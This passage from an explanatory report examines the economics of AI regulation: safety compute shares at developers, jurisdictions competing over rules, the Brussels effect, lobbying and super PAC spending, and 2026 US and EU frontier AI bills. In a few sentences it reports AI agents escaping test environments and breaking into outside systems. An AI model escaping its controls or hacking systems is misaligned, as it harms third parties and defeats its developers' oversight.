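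The grants and public funds in the table are older than the company figures, so they can't be used to calculate the current ratio of safety to capability spending, but the difference in scale is large. At the rate Goldman Sachs forecast, the industry would spend $40 million in about 15 minutes. Comparing that spending with research grants is unfair because much of it would pay for serving customers. Anthropic's 6 percent is a better comparison because it compares safety with other research in the same company.

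That percentage is a share of research compute only. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers takes at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If research took all the rest, safety received roughly 4 percent of the total. In the same week, AI-driven research took about 12 percent of research compute, twice as much as safety, though some work could belong to both categories. A share of compute is also a poor measure of what the company learned. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent would speed up safety learning by only about a fifth.

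Safety research's share of a company's computing power can also shrink without anyone cutting its budget. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, the pledged capacity would be only 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

Counting staff would raise similar questions, since an engineer who makes a model follow instructions could belong to either a safety team or a product team. Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) analysed 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, using a language model to classify each from its title. The share classified as safety research fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The decline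 at Anthropic might mean only that its product teams had begun to publish more. A blog post may also represent far more or less work than a paper.

Secrecy biases these counts. A commenter on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects, and publishes 15 of each. Half of its publications would be about safety, although only a tenth of its research was. The objection undermines publication counts as a measure of effort, but it also suggests that much safety research gives the company doing it little advantage, since companies tend to keep research that gives them an advantage and publish what they can share without losing one.

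More companies may soon publish figures like Anthropic's. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic released its methods so that other frontier developers could make the same measurements. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs, although separating safety from capability research remains difficult. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace, which suggests that the 6 percent partly reflects what its competitors are doing.

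## How jurisdictions compete over AI rules

A law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but each government can bind only the developers within its jurisdiction. Governments also compete with each other. One with strict rules may lose jobs, investment and tax revenue to one with looser rules, while much of the safety its rules provide benefits people abroad.

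### When a developer can choose its rules

Suppose a developer will build its next research and training site in either North or South, two countries of equal size. Hosting the site is worth $8 billion to a country. A safety rule would cost the developer $1 billion and prevent $12 billion of harm, of which $3 billion would fall on North, $3 billion on South and $6 billion on the rest of the world. The rule covers only models built in the country that adopts it. If both countries have the same rules, the developer is equally likely to choose either, so the expected value to each country is $4 billion. If only one country has the rule, the developer chooses the other.

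| North | South | North's expected gain | South's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Strict | Lax | $0 | $8 billion |
| Lax | Strict | $8 billion | $0 |
| Lax | Lax | $4 billion | $4 billion |

In this race to the bottom, each country does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both are lax and get $4 billion instead of $7 billion. Neither attracts more investment than if both had been strict. The rest of the world, which had no say, loses $6 billion of protection.

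With *n* equal countries, a strict country gains by undercutting the others when

V(n − 1)/n > h,

where *V* is the value of hosting the developer and *h* is the country's own share of the harm that the rule prevents. In the example, undercutting wins $4 billion of investment and gives up $3 billion of protection. With ten countries competing for the same site, it would win $7.2 billion. If *h* were $5 billion, two strict countries would have no reason to undercut each other, but a country that expected the other to be lax would still be lax too.

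The race also depends on the developer being able to move and on harm crossing borders. If the developer were already in North and moving would cost it $2 billion, it would stay and pay the $1 billion to comply, so North could be strict even if South were not. If all $12 billion of the harm fell on the host, South would lose more than it gained by attracting the developer with lax rules.

Game theorists have mostly left competition between jurisdictions out of their models of AI regulation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), for example, models users, developers and regulators. It acknowledges that companies might relocate to avoid burdensome rules, but leaves competition between regulatory blocs to future work.

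### Rules that follow the customer

The race in the example happens because North's rule covers only models built in North. Suppose the rule instead covered every model sold there. The developer earns $5 billion from North's customers, so it would pay the $1 billion to keep them. It would have to pay this wherever it built the model, so South could no longer attract the developer by being lax.

South's residents may also get the safer model even if South passes no law. Selling the safer model there might cost the developer $0.2 billion in lost sales, because it is slower or refuses more requests. Building and maintaining a separate version for South might cost $0.5 billion. With those costs, the developer would sell the safer model everywhere.

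The political scientist David Vogel called this upward pressure the California effect, after the state's car emissions standards. Carmakers could not ignore such a large market, and once they had paid to meet its standards, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies around the world adopt European Union (EU) rules because the EU market is also too large to ignore.

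Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They separate a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside Europe, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. The de facto effect is more likely when

- the market is large and multinational companies serve it;
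- the rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- regulators have the expertise to write and enforce them well;
- customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or worse;
- keeping two versions costs more than selling one.

They therefore expected the rules for "high-risk" systems to spread in medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less in credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

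The last condition matters most for frontier models. A developer can easily switch off a filter for one country. But if a rule changes how it trains the model, a second version requires a second training run, so selling one model everywhere becomes much more attractive.

The country that regulates still pays for inspectors whose work also protects other countries. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposes that governments license competing private regulators, sees a benefit in letting poorer jurisdictions free ride on the oversight of richer ones. It also warns that governments as a whole might then spend too little on oversight. The Brussels effect can therefore replace a race to the bottom with free riding, which is an improvement but may still leave oversight underfunded.

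### What can leave and what stays

Regulatory arbitrage means moving activity, or arranging it on paper, so that it falls under weaker rules. A change on paper can be quick. In 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas, which didn't require moving any factories.

| Part of the business | How easily it moves | What holds it in place |
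|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Very easily | Tax and company law |
| Release dates | Very easily, country by country | Lost sales |
| Training runs | Fairly easily, between existing data centres | Chips, power and security |
| Internal use of a model | Fairly easily | Staff and security |
| Staff | Slowly | Visas, families and other employers nearby |
| Power supply | Hardly at all | Years of construction |
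| Customers | Not at all | Their homes and businesses |

A rule about sales covers any AI system that needs customers. It may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example to do AI research, which could be among the most dangerous uses. A better-drafted rule applies to any company that does business in the country, wherever it trains or uses its models.

The original FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, took this approach. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill covered any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counted affiliates' revenue and spending together so a company could not avoid the stricter tiers by splitting up. It also let the government restrict internal use in an emergency.

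### How far polluters moved

Economists have studied a similar race in environmental policy for decades. A pollution haven is a place that attracts dirty industry with weak rules.

Rema Hanna found in 2010 that the US Clean Air Act caused regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. These firms did not favour developing countries. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. For the average industry, the imports they attributed to regulatory costs equalled about 10 percent of the growth in trade.

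Activity also shifts within a country. Michael Greenstone found that, over 15 years, American counties under stricter Clean Air Act rules lost about 590,000 jobs relative to other counties. Part of that difference was work moving from one county to another, so the national loss was smaller. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

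North and South would not race to relax their rules if doing so attracted little investment. If the investment were divisible and a country that relaxed its rule drew away only a tenth of the other's $4 billion, it would gain $0.4 billion. But the rule would then cover only 45 percent of the activity, so the country that relaxed it would lose protection worth about $1.65 billion to itself.

AI companies may be more mobile than polluters. Moving a training run between data centres is easier than moving a steel mill. Pollution controls were also a small part of most manufacturers' costs, whereas a long compulsory delay could make a frontier developer lose its lead. The environmental evidence is a good reason to doubt that every strict rule drives companies away, but it doesn't show how AI developers would respond to a limit on their research.

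### Threats and actual moves

The clearest example of relocation in AI is Uber's self-driving car programme. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 of its cars because Uber refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there, and within days the governor suspended the company's tests. Arizona had gained the investment but also suffered the harm, which gave it a reason to tighten its rules. A state would have less reason to do so if the victims lived elsewhere.

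Frontier developers have mostly threatened to leave jurisdictions over AI rules rather than actually leaving. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but a few days later he said it had no plans to leave. The EU passed the law the next year, and OpenAI kept selling there.

Companies have, however, withheld products from the EU. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would keep its new AI features out of the EU that year, and blamed the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025. That month, Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that denied rights to people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use products that others built with the models.

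Withholding a product differs from relocating. Europe lost no laboratories or tax revenue in either case, and the company gave up sales. But European customers went without the product, which puts political pressure on a government even when its rule applies to sales and companies can't escape it by moving. The model of North and South doesn't include this pressure.

California is a better test of relocation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and none of the three left in response. But the law is light. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at its stock-market launch at $1.3 trillion. That is more than a million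 times the maximum fine for a violation, so a company is unlikely to move its staff to avoid the law.

### Europe's delay and its new powers

The EU has delayed one part of the AI Act while starting to enforce another. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In April, the newsletter The Framework (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the member states broadly agreed to postpone these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July that the change had taken effect.

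Europe was under plenty of competitive pressure when it delayed the high-risk duties, and that pressure may explain the delay. Abiri describes the Trump administration urging allies to deregulate, and cites a 2025 European Commission plan that stressed competitiveness. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, which would have justified some delay without any foreign pressure. The duties apply to systems sold or used in Europe, so a developer couldn't have avoided them by moving. If competition did cause the delay, it was probably competition to adopt AI quickly rather than to host developers.

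Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever was higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If a fifth of that revenue came from Europe, the fine would take 15 percent of its European revenue, which is painful but not enough to make it leave. If only 2 percent came from Europe, the fine would exceed its European revenue, and withholding its models there might cost less.

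Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe can regulate these companies' products but not some of the riskiest things they do before selling them.

### State laws and federal preemption

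American states have so far copied and strengthened one another's frontier laws. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that New York's governor wanted to replace the text of the state's RAISE Act with California's wording. That would have weakened the bill, but the law New York ended up with has a shorter reporting deadline and higher maximum fines than California's. Illinois added a compulsory audit. The comparison below draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

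| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million if repeated | $3 million if repeated |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |

If jurisdictions were simply in a race to the bottom, we would expect the opposite, especially in California, which had the most investment to lose. California's confidence may come from developers' dependence on staff and customers in the state. Illinois risked little because none of the leading developers has its headquarters there.

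The strongest pressure to weaken AI rules came from the federal government. Supporters of preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, first tried to block state AI laws without putting much in their place. They proposed a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI rules in December. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* recounts that the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to a fairly mild transparency law proposed by a Republican legislator in Utah.

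In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in the draft Great American AI Act, which would have created federal duties for frontier developers and barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper found that the draft's main safety provisions borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws. This was an example of the California effect, although the draft would have stopped California from enforcing its own law. LawAI, a legal research group, advised against passing the draft but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent start.

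The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced the following month, also barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. Such a patchwork is a real burden, but the burden was still small because the state laws were so alike. It would grow if states imposed incompatible requirements.

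By December, the leading proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
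| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development, because the government's AI testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight. Most of the Act's measures would start after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would start much sooner.

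Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the proposal's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Either a floor or a ceiling would stop states from undercutting each other if it came with a binding federal rule. With a floor, a state could still adopt stronger protections and perhaps lead others to do the same. A ceiling would fix protection at whatever level Congress chose, and the 2025 moratorium would have fixed it close to zero.

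None of this is law yet, and the other approach still has support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Campaign money and public alarm after AI agents broke into outside systems are also influencing the debate. The move towards a floor is therefore weak evidence that regulatory competition itself raises standards.

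California may provide a harder test of whether AI rules cause developers to relocate. In November, a report commissioned by its governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more powerful successors, and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations from January. A cap would restrict internal research, which is easier to move than customers, and would cost developers far more than SB 53 does. If it applied only to work done in California, a developer could run the same research from a data centre in another state. A federal floor would prevent developers from avoiding the cap that way, but they could still move the research abroad.

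### Open-weight models

Even if every company stays, a rule can also fail because users switch to models developed under laxer rules. Climate economists use the term leakage for a similar effect, in which emissions cut in a strict country partly reappear in a lax one. In AI, leakage happens mainly through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

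Some people blocked by a national rule will switch to a less restricted model, just as some people blocked by one company's misuse filter do. A government that counts only dangerous uses of its own companies' models will therefore overestimate how much harm its rule prevents.

Leakage grows as open models catch up. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, and argues that governments therefore gain little lasting advantage by sacrificing safety for speed. The same figures weaken the case for relying on national rules alone. If a foreign open-weight model matches a restricted one six months later, the restriction gives banks and hospitals only about six months to repair their defences, though that time may be very valuable.

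The Brussels effect is weak for open models, because a developer that gives its model away may have no sales to lose in the strict market. A government can withhold trade from the developer's home country or, less drastically, regulate the cloud companies that run large open models within its borders. It has much less control over models small enough to run on a user's own computer.

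## Concentrated costs and scattered beneficiaries

Even a government with no foreign competitors would find it hard to pass rules against structural harm. The cost usually falls on a few companies that notice it at once, while the benefit is spread thinly across many people, most of whom will never hear of the rule.

Suppose a rule would cost five developers $2 billion each and save 300 million people $100 each. The public would gain $30 billion in total, three times the developers' combined loss of $10 billion, but each developer has 20 million times as much at stake as each member of the public. Suppose also that a $50 million lobbying campaign, for or against the rule, would shift its chance of passing by 10 percentage points.

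| Campaign | Expected gain to the whole group | Expected gain to each member | Would one member pay for all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, against the rule | $1 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| Public, for the rule | $3 billion | $10 | No |

Any one of the developers could pay for the whole campaign and still expect a net gain of $150 million. A member of the public who gave $10 would raise the rule's chance of passing by 2 in 100 million, an increase worth about 0.0002 cents to the giver. The public could match the developers' spending if each of its 300 million members gave 17 cents, but nobody can make them contribute.

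### Olson on lobbying

Olson argued that a favourable law is a public good for everyone it favours, including those who did nothing to obtain it. An industry with a few large firms can still lobby for one because it is often a privileged group, like the five developers above. Large groups lobby too, but Olson thought that most of them did so as a by-product of providing other services to their members. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and farmers joined farm organisations partly for cheap insurance. The organisations then spent some of the dues on politics.

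Olson called consumers, taxpayers and others without such an organisation "forgotten groups". Most people who stand to lose influence as AI spreads belong to one. Workers have a reason to pay union dues because a union can defend them when an employer replaces them. It is hard to think of a service that would persuade the general public to join a lobby against gradual disempowerment.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

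The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. The classification is best known from *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public |
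| **Many pay** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on broad opinion |

Car safety is the usual example of entrepreneurial politics. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the resulting scandal helped Congress pass a national safety law the next year. Nader acted on behalf of drivers, who had not organised, and the company's behaviour gave him publicity.

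Most remedies for structural harm from AI involve the same kind of politics.

| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits | Likely politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor: a legal minimum share of budget or compute for safety | A few frontier developers | Everyone whom safer models protect | Entrepreneurial |
| Audit rule | The same developers | The public, and the auditors who get the work | Entrepreneurial, with a small organised group in favour |
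| Notice and severance pay before AI replaces staff | Employers | Workers in the affected jobs | Interest-group, where those workers have a union |
| Cap on military autonomy | Weapons makers and some military commands | People in every country | Entrepreneurial |
| Testing institute funded by taxes | Taxpayers | The public | Majoritarian |

Worker protection has the best-organised supporters. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's writers went on strike and won limits on the studios' use of AI. But a union protects people who already have jobs, and graduates who are never hired have no vote in it. A cap on military autonomy is probably the hardest of these measures to pass, because most of the people it would protect live abroad and its opponents can argue that it helps an enemy.

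Wilson argued that the politics of a rule depend partly on who people think bears its costs, so a company can try to change those politics without changing the rule. If it persuades voters that an audit requirement will eliminate jobs or let China win the AI race, they begin to see the costs as falling on everyone.

### Harm that is hard to see

Structural harm also has no identifiable victim, which makes the undersupply of remedies worse than Wilson's table suggests. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money for a named girl who needs an operation, but few will weep over a slight rise in preventable deaths caused by underfunded state hospitals. A worker who misses a promotion cannot show that AI was responsible, and a citizen whose vote matters a little less has no visible injury to point to.

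Successful prevention is also invisible. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated in 2009 that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness saved about $15 of later damage, but found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh points out that governments had warning of pandemics from SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks, but many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID arrived.

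Many of the people who would benefit do not exist yet. Leigh writes that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate the living for protecting them. Even living people have trouble getting politicians to look far ahead. If the $30 billion benefit in the example arrived at $1 billion a year for 30 years, a politician would see $4 billion of it during a four-year term, against $10 billion of costs that companies would complain about immediately.

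### Lobbying and campaign money

The theory predicts that AI companies will organise early and outspend the public, and lobbying in Washington fits that reasonably well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. The growth has come mainly from the newer companies. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled in the first half of the year while Google's and Microsoft's barely changed, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises the *Financial Times*.

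These sums are small compared with what is at stake. At the third-quarter rate, the three companies in POGO's count would spend $30 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the cost of the rule in the example. Gordon Tullock raised the same puzzle about American politics in general in 1972, and economists still disagree about the answer. Money may buy less than people assume, or a few well-informed lobbyists may be cheap and effective, in which case low spending is a poor measure of influence.

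Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups linked to the industry, and argues that this money drowns out everyone else. But the total is a poor measure of opposition to regulation because it includes donors on both sides.

Leading the Future, the largest group on the side of light regulation, is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, Brockman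 withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected, and another founding donor, Ron Conway, reportedly regretted giving at all. The article adds that by mid-October the network was spending $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Groups that want stronger rules were raising money by then. Anthropic backs the biggest, Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave the group $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Guardrails Alliance had just announced $1.65 million in new donations, and a new group, Tomorrow Together, had just announced $4 million in spending.

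The two main networks spent on opposite sides of a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Neither side got the result it wanted, though safety advocates fared better. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

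### Opinion polls and the November elections

Most Americans favour more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more and 12 percent wanted less, with majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanting more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press poll in which 64 percent said the pace was too fast and 8 percent said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

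None of this contradicts Olson, who never claimed that the public disagreed with its own interests. A politician cares about how many people will change their vote over an issue. In a district where 66,000 voters want a rule and 12,000 don't, a politician gains votes by opposing it if 2,000 opponents but only 1,000 supporters would switch candidates over it. Navigator Research found that AI still ranked below inflation and the economy as a priority, and few people in the Associated Press poll thought either party had an advantage on it.

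The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits part of that result to opposition to AI data centres. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general-election race was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost despite $4.8 million of support, by Stan's figures. Public First succeeded in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also lists a failure in Alabama, where Public First put $960,000 behind a Republican in the primary who then lost the general election.

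Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy, so the results shouldn't be read as a referendum on AI regulation. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters were most concerned about the economy. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that rich donors with no particular interest in AI also did badly.

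Success rates are also a bad guide to what the money achieved. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI groups modelled themselves on, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman could still advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Money given to a candidate who is sure to win can't change the outcome, but it may well buy a friendly hearing afterwards, which election results don't measure.

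### What the theory missed

The industry's early victories were much as Olson would have expected. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them for serious failures. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it. But a year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how the three laws mainly require transparency. Complying with them costs a large developer little. So the companies probably weakened regulation without stopping it.

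Wilson's entrepreneurs explain part of this, because a politician who becomes known for an issue benefits personally from supplying a public good. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind both bills, came back with a version that could pass, and Bores did similar work in New York.

Under Olson's theory, a single wealthy donor can be enough to fund a campaign on the public's behalf. The public's campaign in the opening example cost $50 million and had an expected value of $3 billion. A donor who valued other people's gains at only 2 cents on the dollar would value the campaign at $60 million, and would pay for all of it if they could afford to. One such donor would make the 300 million people what Olson called a privileged group, meaning a group in which at least one member has reason to pay for the whole good alone. AI has made some people rich who also worry about it, including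 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Relying on them is a fragile way to represent the public, since donors choose the causes and can stop giving whenever they like.

Alarming incidents created political pressure that money could not. Hashim and Irwin argue that Leading the Future's worst mistake was failing to foresee the rogue AI incidents of 2026 and the ensuing backlash, which made it untenable to override state laws without a federal replacement. An AI agent that breaks into someone's computers has identifiable victims, unlike a slow loss of influence. Laws passed after such incidents may therefore address escaped agents but not slower harms.

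Data centres attract opposition for a similar reason. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed having one in their community. This is close to what the theory predicts, because the noise and the demand for power and water affect particular neighbours, who know one another and can fill a town hall. Blocking a data centre does little to reduce structural risk, however, if the developer builds it in the next county.

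### Developers that ask for rules

The simple theory has most trouble explaining why companies lobby for their own regulation. One explanation, which George Stigler gave in 1971, is that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. That would make an apparently entrepreneurial measure a case of client politics. Critics were making this charge, usually called "regulatory capture", by September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that month that "capture" was the wrong word because big business had originated the regulations. Amodei followed with a plan for legislation in November, and Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan regulatory capture. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a November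 article for Tom's Hardware, observes that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge.

Fixed compliance costs can favour large developers over small ones. A $100 million compliance programme would take 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 25 percent for one with $400 million. The larger company might gain more from its rival's difficulties than it spends on compliance.

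A developer can also want rules for reasons other than keeping newcomers out. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a rule binding both developers would leave each $1.4 billion better off, so each would ask for regulation even if no newcomer could enter the market. Their public statements would sound the same as those of a company seeking protection from competition, so the terms of a rule are better evidence of a developer's motive. California's law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The small company in the example would escape most of the burden, which suggests that the law was not meant to crush start-ups.

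The argument about Chinese models also depends on which models the law restricts. A limit on how fast American companies may develop AI would help their Chinese competitors. It would protect the American companies only if the law also restricted foreign or open-weight models, which would make the proposal much more suspect. Amodei's plan would fall most heavily on the companies with the strongest models, though Sacks could fairly answer that making everyone wait equally preserves the leader's position. A company may well be motivated by both concern about the danger and commercial interest, and that conflict of interest doesn't make the danger less real.

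### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

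Safety advocates were furious about the draft. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, because the draft made models harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Developers could pay those evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The fee rule does not prevent this, because a developer can hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

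By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the passage. Its draft would have made compliance fairly cheap for everyone, including Anthropic, whereas a company that wanted to shut out competitors would more likely have asked for expensive licences and strict auditors. The episode is therefore evidence against Sacks's version of the charge and for a simpler one, that a company which sincerely wants regulation will still prefer a mild form of it. It also suggests that scattered beneficiaries can have an effect if a few specialists read bills for them, although these specialists saw the draft only because it leaked.

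### Europe's national champions

The European Union had a similar fight in 2023 with very little campaign money. Members of the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to include binding duties for the large general-purpose models then known as foundation models. Most of the companies that would have borne the costs were American, with owners and staff who did not vote in Europe, and European governments put up little resistance for several months.

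That changed in November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France now had a promising developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, was one of the most prominent critics of the Parliament's approach. The French and German governments were representing the interests of two small companies, which gave those companies much more influence than a super PAC would have.

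They won only part of what they wanted. The deal negotiators reached in December kept binding duties but reserved the most demanding ones for models that posed a "systemic risk" and gave open-source developers some exemptions. Some members of the Parliament had staked their reputations on the law, and ChatGPT had made the subject famous a year earlier. European companies had much less to spend than American ones, but once some of the cost fell on them, their governments fought to reduce it.

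## Assigning responsibility when no single actor caused the harm

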